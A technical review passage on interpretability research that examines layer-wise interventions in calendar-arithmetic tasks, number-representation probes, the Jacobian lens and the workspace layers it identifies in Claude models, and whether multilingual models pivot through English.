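The correct completion of "Let's do some calendar math. Two months from March is" is "May". Twelve intervals and twelve starting months give 144 such prompts. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) introduced the task. Haim and McNamee gave it to Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and took the highest-scoring of the twelve month names as each model's answer. Llama answered 95% of the prompts correctly, Mistral 85% and Qwen 70%.

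An intervention could push the answer from May to August by changing "March" to "June", by changing "Two" to "Five", or by changing the hidden state at "is", where the model makes its prediction. The first two are input-side interventions. For the month, the vector at layer l is

v(l) = average h(l) at "June" − average h(l) at "March"

and Haim and McNamee added it to the hidden state at "March". For the output-side intervention, they grouped the prompts by the model's answer and added this vector at "is":

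v(l) = average h(l) at "is" when the answer is August − average h(l) at "is" when the answer is May

They scored each intervention by how far it moved the model's preference from May towards August:

[s′(August) − s′(May)] − [s(August) − s(May)]

where s is a month's score before the intervention and s′ its score afterwards. (The printed formula has the old score for May in both brackets, which is probably a misprint, because May would then cancel out.) Suppose May leads August by 14 to 10 before the intervention and by 13 to 12 after it. The result is 3, although the model still answers "May". A positive value therefore shows that the intervention influenced the output scores, but not that it changed the answer.

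In all three models, input-side interventions had the larger effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and output-side interventions in the last third.

### Where the two curves cross

As with the Space Needle prompt, the architecture guarantees some switch from the input token to the last token. Here the output-side vector starts at zero, because the embedding of "is" is the same in all 144 prompts. The only open questions are where the switch happens and how abrupt it is.

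Haim and McNamee define the change point as the intermediate layer where

| output-side effect − input-side effect |

is smallest, using the curve for the interval token ("Two") as the input side. The change point fell at a consistent depth in this task and two similar ones, about days of the week and clock times. When they instead smoothed the curves lightly and looked for the crossing, the estimates for the three tasks agreed to within 2.5% of the model's depth, which is less than one layer in a 32-layer model.

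They describe the transition as sharp, but a crossing point can't show that. If one curve falls from 8 to 0 while the other rises from 0 to 8, both at a steady rate, the curves cross halfway without an abrupt change. The crossing point also depends on the strength of the interventions, since doubling the output-side vectors would probably move it to an earlier layer.

### A more gradual change in the geometry

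Haim and McNamee looked for a matching change in the geometry of hidden states, using Wikipedia text instead of the calendar prompts. They took 1,000 short sequences of 15 tokens and 1,000 long ones of 500–600 tokens, all ending in a full stop, and made a shuffled copy of each. They compared hidden states across sequences, either at the final full stop or at the fourth token from the end, which varies between sequences.

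One measure was the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the hidden states effectively occupy:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is proportional to the variance along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If ten directions share the variance equally, PR is 10, and if one direction has nearly all of it, PR is close to 1. They first scaled every hidden state to the same length, which limits the influence of outliers like those that distort cosine similarity. At the full stop, PR rose and fell in the early layers and then stabilised, so its main changes came well before the change point. At the varying tokens, the curve was broader and often had several peaks.

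They also tested whether sequences with similar hidden states lead to similar predictions. For each pair of sequences, they measured the angle between the hidden states and the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities, averaged over both directions. At the full stop, the correlation between angle and divergence rose gradually with depth. At the varying tokens, it was absent in early layers and became clearly positive only in the late phase. The straight-line distance between hidden states was not consistently related to the predictions at these tokens, because it also depends on vector length.

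Only the angles at varying tokens therefore changed at about the same depth as the intervention results. In shuffled text, the angles had no consistent relationship with the predictions, which suggests that the late correlation doesn't simply follow from how the unembedding works. The other control, an untrained version of each model, covered only the participation ratio, which followed a different course in the untrained models. Neither control tests the intervention curves.

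### Changing only the angle or only the length

If angles matter only late, changing the direction of a hidden state should change the answer only in late layers. To test this, Haim and McNamee scaled all hidden states to length 1 before averaging them. They then gave the target token's hidden state the direction of the average for the desired month or interval and kept its original length. This worked in the late phase at the token "is" but failed at every layer for the input tokens. Changing only the length failed everywhere.

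The failure of the length-only intervention is partly built in. These models normalise the hidden state before the unembedding, and

norm[c × h] = norm[h]

for any positive number c. After the last layer, length therefore can't affect the output at all, whatever information it contains. Haim and McNamee mention normalisation as a possible reason for the importance of angles, but their own explanation leaves it out of the final step and treats length as controlling how concentrated the probabilities are.

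For input tokens, the original intervention worked in early layers but the angle-only version did not, which is harder to understand. "Two" comes before the month, and later tokens can't affect earlier hidden states in a decoder-only model, so the hidden state at "Two" is identical in all twelve prompts that contain it. Adding the average for "Five" and subtracting the average for "Two" therefore produces exactly the hidden state of "Five". The angle-only intervention should produce the same vector with a slightly different length, and the length-only test suggests that length hardly matters.

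These three results are hard to reconcile if the interventions worked as described. Engels and colleagues also found evidence that early directions affect the answer. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the hidden states for months or weekdays lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. Moving a token's hidden state to another point on that circle in early layers changed the output almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state. The failed angle-only interventions are therefore weak evidence that early directions have no causal role.

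### Moving the month or computing the answer

Interventions on an input token such as "March" could stop working because the model has calculated the answer, or because attention has already copied "March" to the last position. Engels and colleagues favour the second explanation. In their patching experiments, the models copied the starting month or day to the last token at layers 15–17, where interventions on the original token lost their effect.

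Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, showed how much calculation can remain after this transfer. While Llama-3-8B added three numbers, they replaced each token's computation in the first 15 layers with an average over prompts that had the same token in that position, which removed information about the other numbers. The last token could then attend to the other tokens only at layers 15 and 16. From layer 17 on, it could attend only to itself and the start token. The restricted model still gave the right answer for 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right.

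In this version of the model, changing a number at its own position after layer 16 can't affect the answer, although the last token still passes through 15 more layers. The experiment shows that two layers of transfer can be enough, but not that the unrestricted model uses only those two. It worked less well for some other calculations, such as multiplying two numbers, where the figure was 71%.

Transfer alone is a less convincing explanation for the rise of the output-side curve, because of how Haim and McNamee grouped the prompts. If a model answers every prompt correctly, the twelve prompts that lead to August include each starting month once and each interval once. So do the twelve that lead to May. Suppose the hidden state at "is" contains only separate copies of the two inputs:

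h = a(month) + b(interval)

Both groups then have the same average, and the output-side vector is zero. The vector can become useful only when the hidden state depends on the combination of month and interval. Wrong answers upset this balance, especially in Qwen, but the output-side curve should still mostly reflect steps after the transfer. The change point, where the two curves cross, therefore doesn't show at which layer either the transfer or the calculation happens.

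### An experiment that separates the two

To distinguish transfer from calculation, researchers can replace only one of the two inputs at the last position. For example, they could run "Two months from March is" and replace only the interval information at "is" with that from "Six months from April is". If the model hasn't added the two inputs yet, it should now answer "September", six months from March. If it has, the answer should stay "May" because the model no longer uses the interval. Replacing the whole hidden state would not distinguish these cases, because the model would answer "October" whether the state contained the two inputs or the finished result.

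Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, ran this kind of experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, one of Haim and McNamee's three models, with slightly different wording ("What month is six months after August?"). They trained a method to find a few directions in the hidden state that carry the month, the interval or the result, and then swapped only those directions between prompts. At the last position, they found the following sequence:

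| Point in the network | Finding at the last position |
|---|---|
| Layer 15 | The interval has arrived |
| Just before the MLP in layer 18 | Swapping only the month or only the interval gives the expected answer over 95% of the time |
| Just after that MLP | Success for the month drops by about 80 points, but swapping the result works almost every time |
| Layers 22–25 | A probe can first reliably find the result's position on the circle of months |

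The transfer and the addition are therefore separate steps, only about three layers apart. A group of 28 neurons in layer 18 does much of the addition. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%.

*A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) had separated the same two steps by changing the numbers in a calculation while either keeping or changing its result. The later MLPs at the last token had much less effect when the result stayed the same, but the effect of attention changed little. This suggests that attention moves the numbers and the MLPs calculate the result.

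For "six months after August", Llama first computes 6 + 8 = 14 in layer 18 and only later converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues moved this intermediate state into an ordinary addition prompt, the model usually gave 14 or 114, but never a month. Llama had also computed the right sum for some questions it answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October". This was true in 63% of the interventions on wrongly answered questions, so the final answer depended on the later conversion.

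This conversion might also explain why Haim and McNamee's change point comes so late. Two thirds of the way through Llama is around layer 21, three layers after the addition. Their average for May combines prompts whose sum is 5 with prompts whose sum is 17, and the model represents these differently until it converts them to a month. The output-side vector may therefore reach full strength only after the conversion. This is speculative, because the prompts differ and the crossing also depends on the strength of the vectors.

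"Prediction-forming" is a reasonable label for the last third of the network on these tasks, if forming a prediction includes converting a sum to a month. The label "context-processing" is less well supported. When an intervention on an input token at layer 10 changes the output, it shows that later layers still need to read that token, but not that layer 10 is processing it. The same intervention would change the output even before the first layer, when the model hasn't processed anything.

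### Clear number patterns in layers where patches fail

Two studies of numbers seem to contradict the idea that late layers control the answer. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) recorded hidden states for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. The distances between these states followed the numbers' logarithms, most clearly in later layers, so the states for 10 and 20 were about as far apart as those for 100 and 200. Cacioli then trained a probe to find a direction for magnitude and pushed hidden states along it while the model compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight".

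In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a push at layer 5 changed the probability of the answer by 0.028 on average, about four times as much as a random push. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the push had only 1.2 times the effect of a random one. The paper gives this late effect as 0.001 in one place and 0.011 in another. In Mistral, the effect also shrank, from 0.011 at layer 13 to 0.001 at layer 22, but it was still more than twice that of a random push, so the contrast between early and late layers is less clear.

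Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, examined the boundaries where numbers gain a digit. In six models, the hidden states of numbers on opposite sides of 10 or 100 were farther apart than their logarithms predicted. Cacioli trained a probe to separate numbers below 10 from the rest and pushed Llama-3-8B-Instruct's hidden states along the resulting direction. The outcome was the change in the model's confidence about which of two numbers was larger, measured as the gap between the scores of the two answers:

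| Layer | Change in confidence | Change from a random push of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

The effect at layer 16 is about 1/34 of the effect at layer 5, not 1/60 as the paper's text states. The push raised confidence at layer 5 but lowered it at layer 8, so the same kind of direction doesn't have a fixed meaning across layers. Even the largest effect is small compared with the model's usual confidence of about 8 and would rarely change an answer.

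Cacioli concludes that the layers with the clearest patterns are not the ones that do the computation. The late pushes may also have been weaker, because Cacioli set their length by the size of the probe's weights. If hidden states double in length, a probe needs weights half as large to give the same output. The push is then half as long and the hidden state twice as long, so the push shrinks to a quarter of its former size relative to the hidden state. Random pushes also lost over three quarters of their effect between layers 5 and 16, which fits this explanation. But the effect of pushes along the probe's direction fell much more, so weaker pushes are unlikely to be the only cause.

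The late pushes may also have come after the model had transferred the number information to the last token. In Llama-3-8B, this transfer happens around layers 15–17 in the calendar and addition tasks. If number comparison has a similar schedule, a push on the number token would work at layers 5 and 8 but have little effect from about layer 16 on. The clear late pattern on that token could still help the model predict whatever follows the number in the text. Such a schedule would also fit Haim and McNamee's late successes, which came from changing the last token.

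This explanation depends on which token positions Cacioli pushed, and the description of the digit-boundary experiment doesn't specify them. If the pushes included the last token, the model might still have been using the information there, but along a different direction from the one the probe found at the number tokens. Cacioli also cautions in the magnitude study that late layers may use magnitude in ways that a push along a single direction can't detect.

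A simple check would be to replace the number token's entire hidden state with that of a different number at each layer in turn. If this changes the comparison at layer 5 but not at layer 23, the model has already used the token's information by then, and no direction at that position could have worked. If the replacement still works at layer 23, the model still uses the information there, and the probe's direction missed it. Engels and colleagues included full replacement in their calendar experiments as an upper limit on the effect of their other interventions.

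## The Jacobian lens and the three layer ranges found in Claude

Feucht and colleagues could tell Llama's sum of 14 apart from its answer, "February", because they knew which intermediate value to look for and trained a method to find it. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is computed by averaging over ordinary text, without a list of concepts or any training. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and used it to divide Claude Sonnet 4.5 into sensory, workspace and motor layers. "Workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which many brain processes share information through a common store. In Claude, it refers to the layers where the lens finds concepts that the model can report and reason with.

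### From the Jacobian to a reading

The logit lens assumes that later layers add nothing to a hidden state. The J-lens estimates how they respond to it. Since h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l)), a small change δ in h(l) changes the next hidden state by (I + F′)δ. Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is, and F′ is a matrix of slopes: how much each coordinate of the layer's update changes when a coordinate of its input changes. Over all the remaining layers, these matrices multiply:

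∂h(L)/∂h(l) = (I + F′(L−1)) … (I + F′(l+1)) (I + F′(l))

The product is the Jacobian for one token position. Attention also carries the change to later positions, so there is a similar matrix for every pair of a position t and a later position t′. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over positions and over 1,000 text excerpts of 128 tokens:

J(l) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t) over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t

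J-lens(h(l)) = softmax( unembedding × norm[ J(l) h(l) ] )

When J(l) is the identity matrix I, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. For Sonnet 4.5, the calculation stopped one layer before the end because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

The matrix J can correct the logit lens when later layers move information between coordinates. Suppose a hidden state is h = (3, 0, 1), and the model scores "Mars" by the second coordinate and the fragment "vah" by the third. The logit lens gives "vah" a score of 1 and "Mars" a score of 0. If later layers typically add half of the first coordinate to the second, then Jh = (3, 1.5, 1), and "Mars" scores higher, with 1.5 against 1. The hidden state already contained the information for "Mars", but in the first coordinate, which the unembedding doesn't use.

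Averaging over texts matters because a single Jacobian depends on how the model is using a concept in that text. When a prompt asks for the colour of Mars, strengthening the "Mars" direction makes "red" more likely. In most other texts about the planet, it makes the word "Mars" more likely. Averaging should therefore keep the effect on "Mars" and weaken the effect on "red".

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1,

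‖Jv‖ = a × ρ(positions) × ρ(contexts)

where a is the average size of the effect of a small push along v. The other two factors run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the effects agree across later positions and across contexts. If a push has a large effect in every text, but in opposite directions in half of them, the effects cancel and the lens misses v. In small transformers trained on artificial sequences, the lens generally ranked hidden variables in the order that the theory predicts. Ostrow and colleagues also warn that an average Jacobian need not resemble the Jacobian of any single prompt. The lens may therefore overlook a step that the model takes only in special contexts.

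The formula also lacks a constant. A linear approximation around a typical hidden state h₀ would be

h(L) ≈ f(h₀) + J(h − h₀)

where f stands for all the remaining layers. The J-lens keeps Jh and drops f(h₀) − Jh₀. It therefore has no counterpart to the tuned lens's bias term, which can favour common tokens whatever the prompt. But it also leaves out anything that later layers add on every prompt, so we should expect it to match the final output poorly.

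### Colour, Mars and red

On the question that Claude could answer with "red" only after identifying Mars, the J-lens showed steps that the tuned lens had skipped. Gurnee and colleagues recorded 25 evenly spaced layers, again numbered by percentage of depth. Going up through them, the J-lens gave the following:

| Part of the network | Top J-lens readings |
|---|---|
| Roughly the first third | Mostly uninterpretable tokens |
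| Early workspace layers | "color" |
| Higher workspace layers | "Mars", then "red" |
| Last few layers | The next token, "red" |

This order is what we would expect if Claude first registers what kind of answer the question needs, then identifies the planet, then retrieves its colour. A researcher who took the first layer with a readable answer as the point of decision would place it later using the J-lens than using the tuned lens, which ranked "red" first from layer 38.

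A reading of "Mars" also doesn't show that Claude uses "Mars" to reach "red". Gurnee and colleagues tested this kind of sequence causally in Claude Opus 4.5 with the arithmetic prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The J-lens ranked 21 first at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. They then changed each value at one layer at a time by adding a difference between average hidden states. Changing the 21 flipped the answer at around layer 71 but not at much earlier or later layers. Changing the 42 flipped it at around layer 79, and changing the 49 did so only in the last few layers.

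The patching vectors came from averages rather than from the lens, so this agreement is good evidence that the lens gives the right layers for the three steps. But it comes from one prompt, and eight layers on this scale correspond to only two recorded layers, so the gap between the steps could be somewhat smaller or larger.

### Five measures of the boundaries

Gurnee and colleagues place the workspace between about layer 38 and layer 92. They call the layers below it sensory and those above it motor. Five measures support this division:

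| Measure | Sensory | Workspace | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA between the lens vectors of different layers | One block of similar layers | A long block | A small block |
| How often a top lens token is the model's next token | Near zero for most of the range | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| Excess kurtosis of the lens scores | Near zero | Higher | Falls |
| How often the top lens token persists at nearby positions | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
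| Share of dimensions that the lens vectors occupy | Small | Much larger | Rises again |

A lens vector is the direction in the hidden state that raises one token's score, so each layer has one for every token in the vocabulary. Excess kurtosis shows whether a few scores stand far above the rest:

excess kurtosis = average of (s − mean)⁴ / variance² − 3

Excess kurtosis is zero for a bell curve, which is roughly what random scores would give. If five tokens out of 50,000 score 20 standard deviations above the mean of an otherwise bell-shaped distribution, it rises to about 15. A low value in the first third of Claude's layers means no small group of tokens stands out there.

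The five measures agree well, but they aren't independent evidence because they all depend on J(l). In the early layers, the lens vectors lie in a small part of the available space. If this is because Jacobians from different prompts cancel when averaged, the cancellation could also make the readings inaccurate, shapeless and unstable. A few outlying vectors can also dominate CKA.

The main problem, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, is that the early layers may contain no concepts that the model could put into words, or the lens may fail to read them. They also write that recording only some of the layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are, and that in some models the transition is more gradual or the blocks contain smaller blocks.

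The upper boundary partly results from how the lens is defined. Near the top, few layers remain to change the hidden state, so J(l) approaches the identity and the lens turns into the logit lens, which must give the model's output at the end. Next-token accuracy therefore has to rise at some point. Gurnee and colleagues call their choice of this boundary "somewhat post-hoc" and say they have no principled definition that separates workspace representations from motor ones. Next-token predictions also sometimes appear within the workspace range.

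*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) shows that layers with meaningful content can look empty because of where the lens is aimed. The paper studies Ouro-2.6B, which runs the same 48 layers four times. A lens aimed at the end of the last pass produced mostly punctuation during the first three passes, while lenses aimed at the end of each pass produced meaningful content from the second pass on. Ouro's training makes the end of every pass directly readable, which Claude's presumably doesn't, so the same failure need not occur in Claude.

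The lens also weakens with distance from the target in an ordinary transformer. In the 64-layer Qwen3.6-27B, the lens's top token matched the final output only 2% of the time from 39 layers away. Yet on a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the concept "Italy" was still readable from that distance. Wang and Reid therefore do not judge whether a lens is usable by its agreement with the output. They count a reading as valid if it ranks the expected concept far above chance and intervening along its direction has an effect.

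*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reused the range of 38–92% of depth on a different model. It fixed the layers in advance so that its own labels could not influence the choice. This was a sensible precaution, but the paper assumes that the boundaries carry over to the new model and doesn't test this.

### Mixtures of two countries

To check the lower boundary without the lens, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude words that were partly one country and partly another. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the embedding of the country with a mixture:

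(1 − α) e(B) + α e(A)

At α = 0 the word is country B, and at α = 1 it is country A. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and recorded the hidden state at the mixed word. At each layer, they calculated how far it had moved from B towards A:

share = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

In the early layers, the share rose roughly in proportion to α. From about layer 38, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them at some value of α. For even mixtures, the shares clustered around 0.5 in the early layers. In later layers, most were near 0 or 1, and the dominant country varied between sentences.

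This supports the view that the model itself, and not just the lens, changes at around that depth, but it doesn't support a sharp boundary at layer 38. Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much α had to change to move the share from 10% to 90%. This width would be 0.8 if the share were exactly proportional to α. It fell steeply over roughly layers 21 to 42, so most of the change happened in layers they label sensory, and Claude had largely settled on a country by layer 38.

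Here too, Claude settles how to interpret an input word. The sentence could continue in many ways after "France", and the hidden state at the country's position need not determine any of them. The experiment therefore shows when Claude interprets the input, which may be long before it chooses an output.

### Swapping and removing concepts

The causal tests exchange one concept for another. For the lens vectors of a source concept s and a target t, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how much of each the hidden state contained and swapped the two amounts:

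h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V contains the two lens vectors as columns, c holds the two amounts, and σ swaps them. A hidden state with 5 units of "spider" and 1 unit of "ant" would then have 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant", with everything else unchanged. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed the answer from 8 to 6.

Over 50 two-step questions, swapping the unspoken intermediate concept produced the matching new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In Sonnet 4.5, this swap took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If the "spider" vector already contained some "8", the two swaps should have worked at the same depth. The gap is therefore good evidence that the model has "spider" available first and uses it to compute "8". But the swaps covered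 every token position and a range of layers, so the success rates don't identify a single layer.

The researchers also averaged hidden states to find a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split each direction into two parts. The part that a few lens vectors could reproduce made up only 10–15% of the direction's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the lens directions in later layers. A small part of the hidden state therefore had most of the effect on the answer, and a similarity measure dominated by the larger part would not detect this.

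Whether a swap worked depended heavily on the subject. Applying one swap to several questions about the same thing, such as a country's capital, language and continent, worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries but in none of 48 for numbers. The model may compute with representations of small numbers that don't line up with the lens vectors for number words.

Two further experiments show why a reading and a causal role need separate tests:

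- Claude read a Spanish passage, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens readings whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" changed the answer when the task was to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. It had no effect when the task was to continue the passage, and Claude went on in Spanish.
- Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires keeping track of the line's length. No numbers appeared in the lens readings, and swapping number concepts didn't move the line break. When the question asked for the length, numbers appeared and the same swap changed the answer.

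In the continuation task, "Spanish" was decodable, but the model didn't need the lens direction for it. In the line-width task, the model used a quantity that the lens couldn't detect. So the model may have information and be using it even when the lens reading is empty.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for tokens among the model's ten most likely outputs. The strongest version of this ablation brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero. It barely affected multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification or finding an answer in a given text. Performance on maths problems held up much better when Claude wrote out its reasoning, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from its own text.

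The ablations also showed that the same concept plays different roles in the earlier and later layers of the workspace range. Claude read sentences that implied a concept, such as France, without naming it, and then had to name either that concept or something else of the same kind. Removing the concept's direction at layers 75–92 made Claude less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it at layers 38–54 had little effect when Claude was supposed to say "France", but Claude said it about five times as often when it was supposed to name something else.

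### The lens that predicts the output worst

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on their six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. They counted a concept as found if it was among the top k tokens at any layer, and combined the results across a range of k values.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Finding known intermediate concepts | J-lens best on all six sets, tuned lens worst overall |
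| Effect of removing the concept's direction, on two-step questions | About twice as large for the J-lens as for the other two |
| Changing the answer by swapping concepts | J-lens most successful in all three Claude models |
| Matching the model's next-token probabilities | Tuned lens best at every depth, J-lens worst through most of the network |

The J-lens was modestly better than the logit lens at finding concepts on two-step questions and substantially better on four of the other sets, including rhymes and misspelled words. The test counted a concept as found if it appeared at any layer, so it does not show whether a lens finds concepts at the right depth.

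The last row of the table means that researchers can't treat the top J-lens token as the model's current prediction of the next word, since the lens averages over effects on later positions too. If they applied the definition of saturation to J-lens readings, they would often place it in the last few layers, because the lens reliably gives the next token only there. Tuned-lens readings would often place it much earlier. Neither result would show when the model's answer became fixed.

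The J-lens is more useful for breaking the question into steps. It can suggest that "Mars" is an intermediate concept and provide a direction to intervene on. If swapping "Mars" for another planet at one layer changes the answer, but the same swap at a later layer does not, the model has probably used "Mars" by the later layer. This would locate the step from planet to colour, which is more precise than identifying a single decision layer.

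### A requested review and the R-lens

An outside interpretability researcher, whom Anthropic asked for a public review, found the two-step swaps and the arithmetic example the most convincing. The reviewer also considered a simpler explanation for the swaps: "France" and "Paris" might share a general direction for Frenchness, which the model combines with "capital city" to reach the answer in one step. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept takes effect earlier than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation. But when the reviewer repeated the test on Qwen3.6-27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts, so the order of steps may be less clear in that model.

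The reviewer sees the J-lens as a rough approximation of a model's working memory, good for suggesting hypotheses but less suited to confirming them. The reviewer also notes that versions of the lens restricted to the current position found concepts only slightly better than the logit lens did. Most of the J-lens's measured advantage therefore seems to come from including what the model might output later.

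The R-lens casts doubt on the idea that early layers hold nothing the lens could read. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, compares the R-lens with the J-lens and credits the fitted lenses to Blank et al. The model runs as usual, but the R-lens calculates the slopes differently. To stop errors from building up over many layers, it treats the divisor in each normalisation and a scaling factor inside the MLPs as constants, and splits the credit evenly where an MLP multiplies two values.

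With these changes, concepts became readable much earlier:

| Token in the prompt | Concept | R-lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jordan" (after "Michael") | basketball | layer 4 | layer 20 |
| "sushi" | Japan | layer 2 | layer 14 |
| "aganst" (misspelled) | against | layer 4 | never |
| "Verona" | Italy | around layer 5 | ranked below 1,000 |

According to the R-lens paper, early layers contain concepts that a model could put into words. The evidence is strong for simple associations like these, so the J-lens's noisy early readings are a poor reason to call those layers empty. The evidence also fits the causal tracing results, in which models retrieve facts about a subject fairly early, at the subject's own token.

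It is less clear whether these early concepts function as a workspace in Gurnee and colleagues' sense. The link from "Verona" to Italy could be a fixed association that the model can't yet combine with anything else. The R-lens developers found that removing R-lens directions in the first half of the layers usually lowered accuracy on two-step questions more than removing J-lens directions did. But the first half extends well past 38% of depth, so the loss could come from layers already in the proposed workspace. The developers also didn't test Claude.

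The number of layer ranges also depends on the lens. In Qwen3.6-27B, CKA between J-lens vectors showed four or five ranges, while CKA between R-lens vectors showed two or three. The two lenses calculate slopes differently for the same network, so at least some of the ranges must come from the method.

### A failed replication on GPT-2

The forum post on GPT-2 that found the correlation with token frequency was mainly a failed attempt to replicate the J-lens. On 60 prompts, the logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium, the post reports that the J-lens won at one layer of 23, but it gives median ranks of 220 for the logit lens and 221 for the J-lens. Because a lower number is better, those ranks would make that layer a narrow loss for the J-lens too.

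This test doesn't contradict the Claude results, because the J-lens is also the worst of the three at predicting Claude's next token. A second test measured predictions one to five tokens ahead, which is closer to the lens's purpose, and the J-lens did worse there too. In GPT-2 medium, the gap grew with the number of tokens ahead. But the most likely words a few positions ahead aren't the same as an intermediate concept, and the replication didn't test whether the lens could find concepts like "Mars".

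Outlier coordinates complicate the comparison. When the post's author kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J, the J-lens won at 7 of 11 layers, but it won because its top tokens were common ones. Its readings contained only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas. The entries kept traced back to two of the three coordinates that Timkey and van Schijndel had found to dominate cosine similarity in GPT-2.

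The first tokens of each text seem to have distorted the average too. Leaving out the first 32 positions when calculating J improved the typical rank in the early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, though the logit lens still did far better. In Sonnet 4.5, leaving out early positions did not meaningfully improve the results. GPT-2's massive activations at the start of a text could plausibly explain the difference, but nobody has tested this.

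Model size could also matter. GPT-2 small and medium have 124 and 355 million parameters, while the smallest model in which Wang and Reid found a workspace has 2.6 billion. The R-lens also had no advantage over the J-lens in the smallest models tested. But GPT-2 differs from the newer models in design and training as well as size, and Belrose and colleagues had found that the logit lens works unusually well on it. Separating these explanations would require testing models that differ only in size, using two-step questions that even the smallest can answer.

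## Whether multilingual models settle on an answer in English first

Researchers have used lenses, similarity scores and interventions to study whether a multilingual model prompted in French or Chinese first finds its answer in English and then translates it. The idea is plausible because English dominates the training text of many models. English makes up 89.7% of the training text for Llama 2, the model family in the first of these studies, and Chinese makes up 0.13%.

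### From "fleur" to "flower" to 花

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, gave Llama 2 four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", and an opening quotation mark. The right continuation is 花, the Chinese word for flower. They chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English so that they could use the logit lens at the last position to follow the probabilities of "flower" and 花 from layer to layer. Two other tasks were to repeat a Chinese word and to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. They avoided the tuned lens because its training would remove the English readings they were looking for.

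In translation and gap-filling, neither word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word then rose sharply around the middle and declined again, while the Chinese word grew slowly, overtook it and shot up in the last five layers. The pattern was similar in all three sizes of Llama 2. For translation into Chinese in the 80-layer version, Wendler and colleagues describe three phases:

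| Layers | Entropy of the lens reading | Token energy | More probable word | Proposed space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | Neither | Input |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English | Concept |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese | Output |

An entropy of 15 bits would mean that the lens spread its probability evenly over all 32,000 tokens. Token energy, E, measures how closely a hidden state h aligns with the vectors u that make up the unembedding, one for each token:

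E² = average of cos²(h, u) over all tokens / average of cos²(u, u′) over all pairs of tokens

A low value means that much of the hidden state points in directions that hardly affect any token's score, so the logit lens can't detect that part. Wendler and colleagues therefore interpret the middle layers of Llama 2 as representing concepts rather than translating into English words. In their account, these concepts lie closer to English tokens than to Chinese ones because the model has seen so much more English, which makes English a pivot for meaning rather than vocabulary.

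The low token energy is evidence that the middle layers contain more than an English word. But it doesn't show that the rest is a concept, since it could also be information about the prompt or the task.

The method of counting probabilities also favours English somewhat. For "flower", it adds up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word, including "f" and "fl", with and without a leading space. Far fewer tokens could begin a Chinese character. This can't fully explain the English readings, because in the paper's example the lens gives the complete word "flower".

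### Similar hidden states for translated prompts

*LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) combined lens readings with hidden-state similarity, mainly in the 64-layer Qwen-3-32B and the smaller Bloom-7.1B. The models answered exam questions in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. At each layer, the researchers took the top logit-lens token for every generated position, joined these tokens into words and ran a language-identification program on them. They also averaged the hidden states over each prompt and computed the cosine similarity between the averages for the English version and its translation.

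In Qwen, English dominated the readings until about layer 55. From layers 6 to 55, cosine similarity with the English version was close to 0.99 for Spanish and French, 0.95–0.97 for Arabic and Japanese, and just under 0.9 for Hindi. The similarity then fell slightly. Tamo and colleagues infer that early layers bring the languages together, middle layers reason about the task, and late layers produce the output language.

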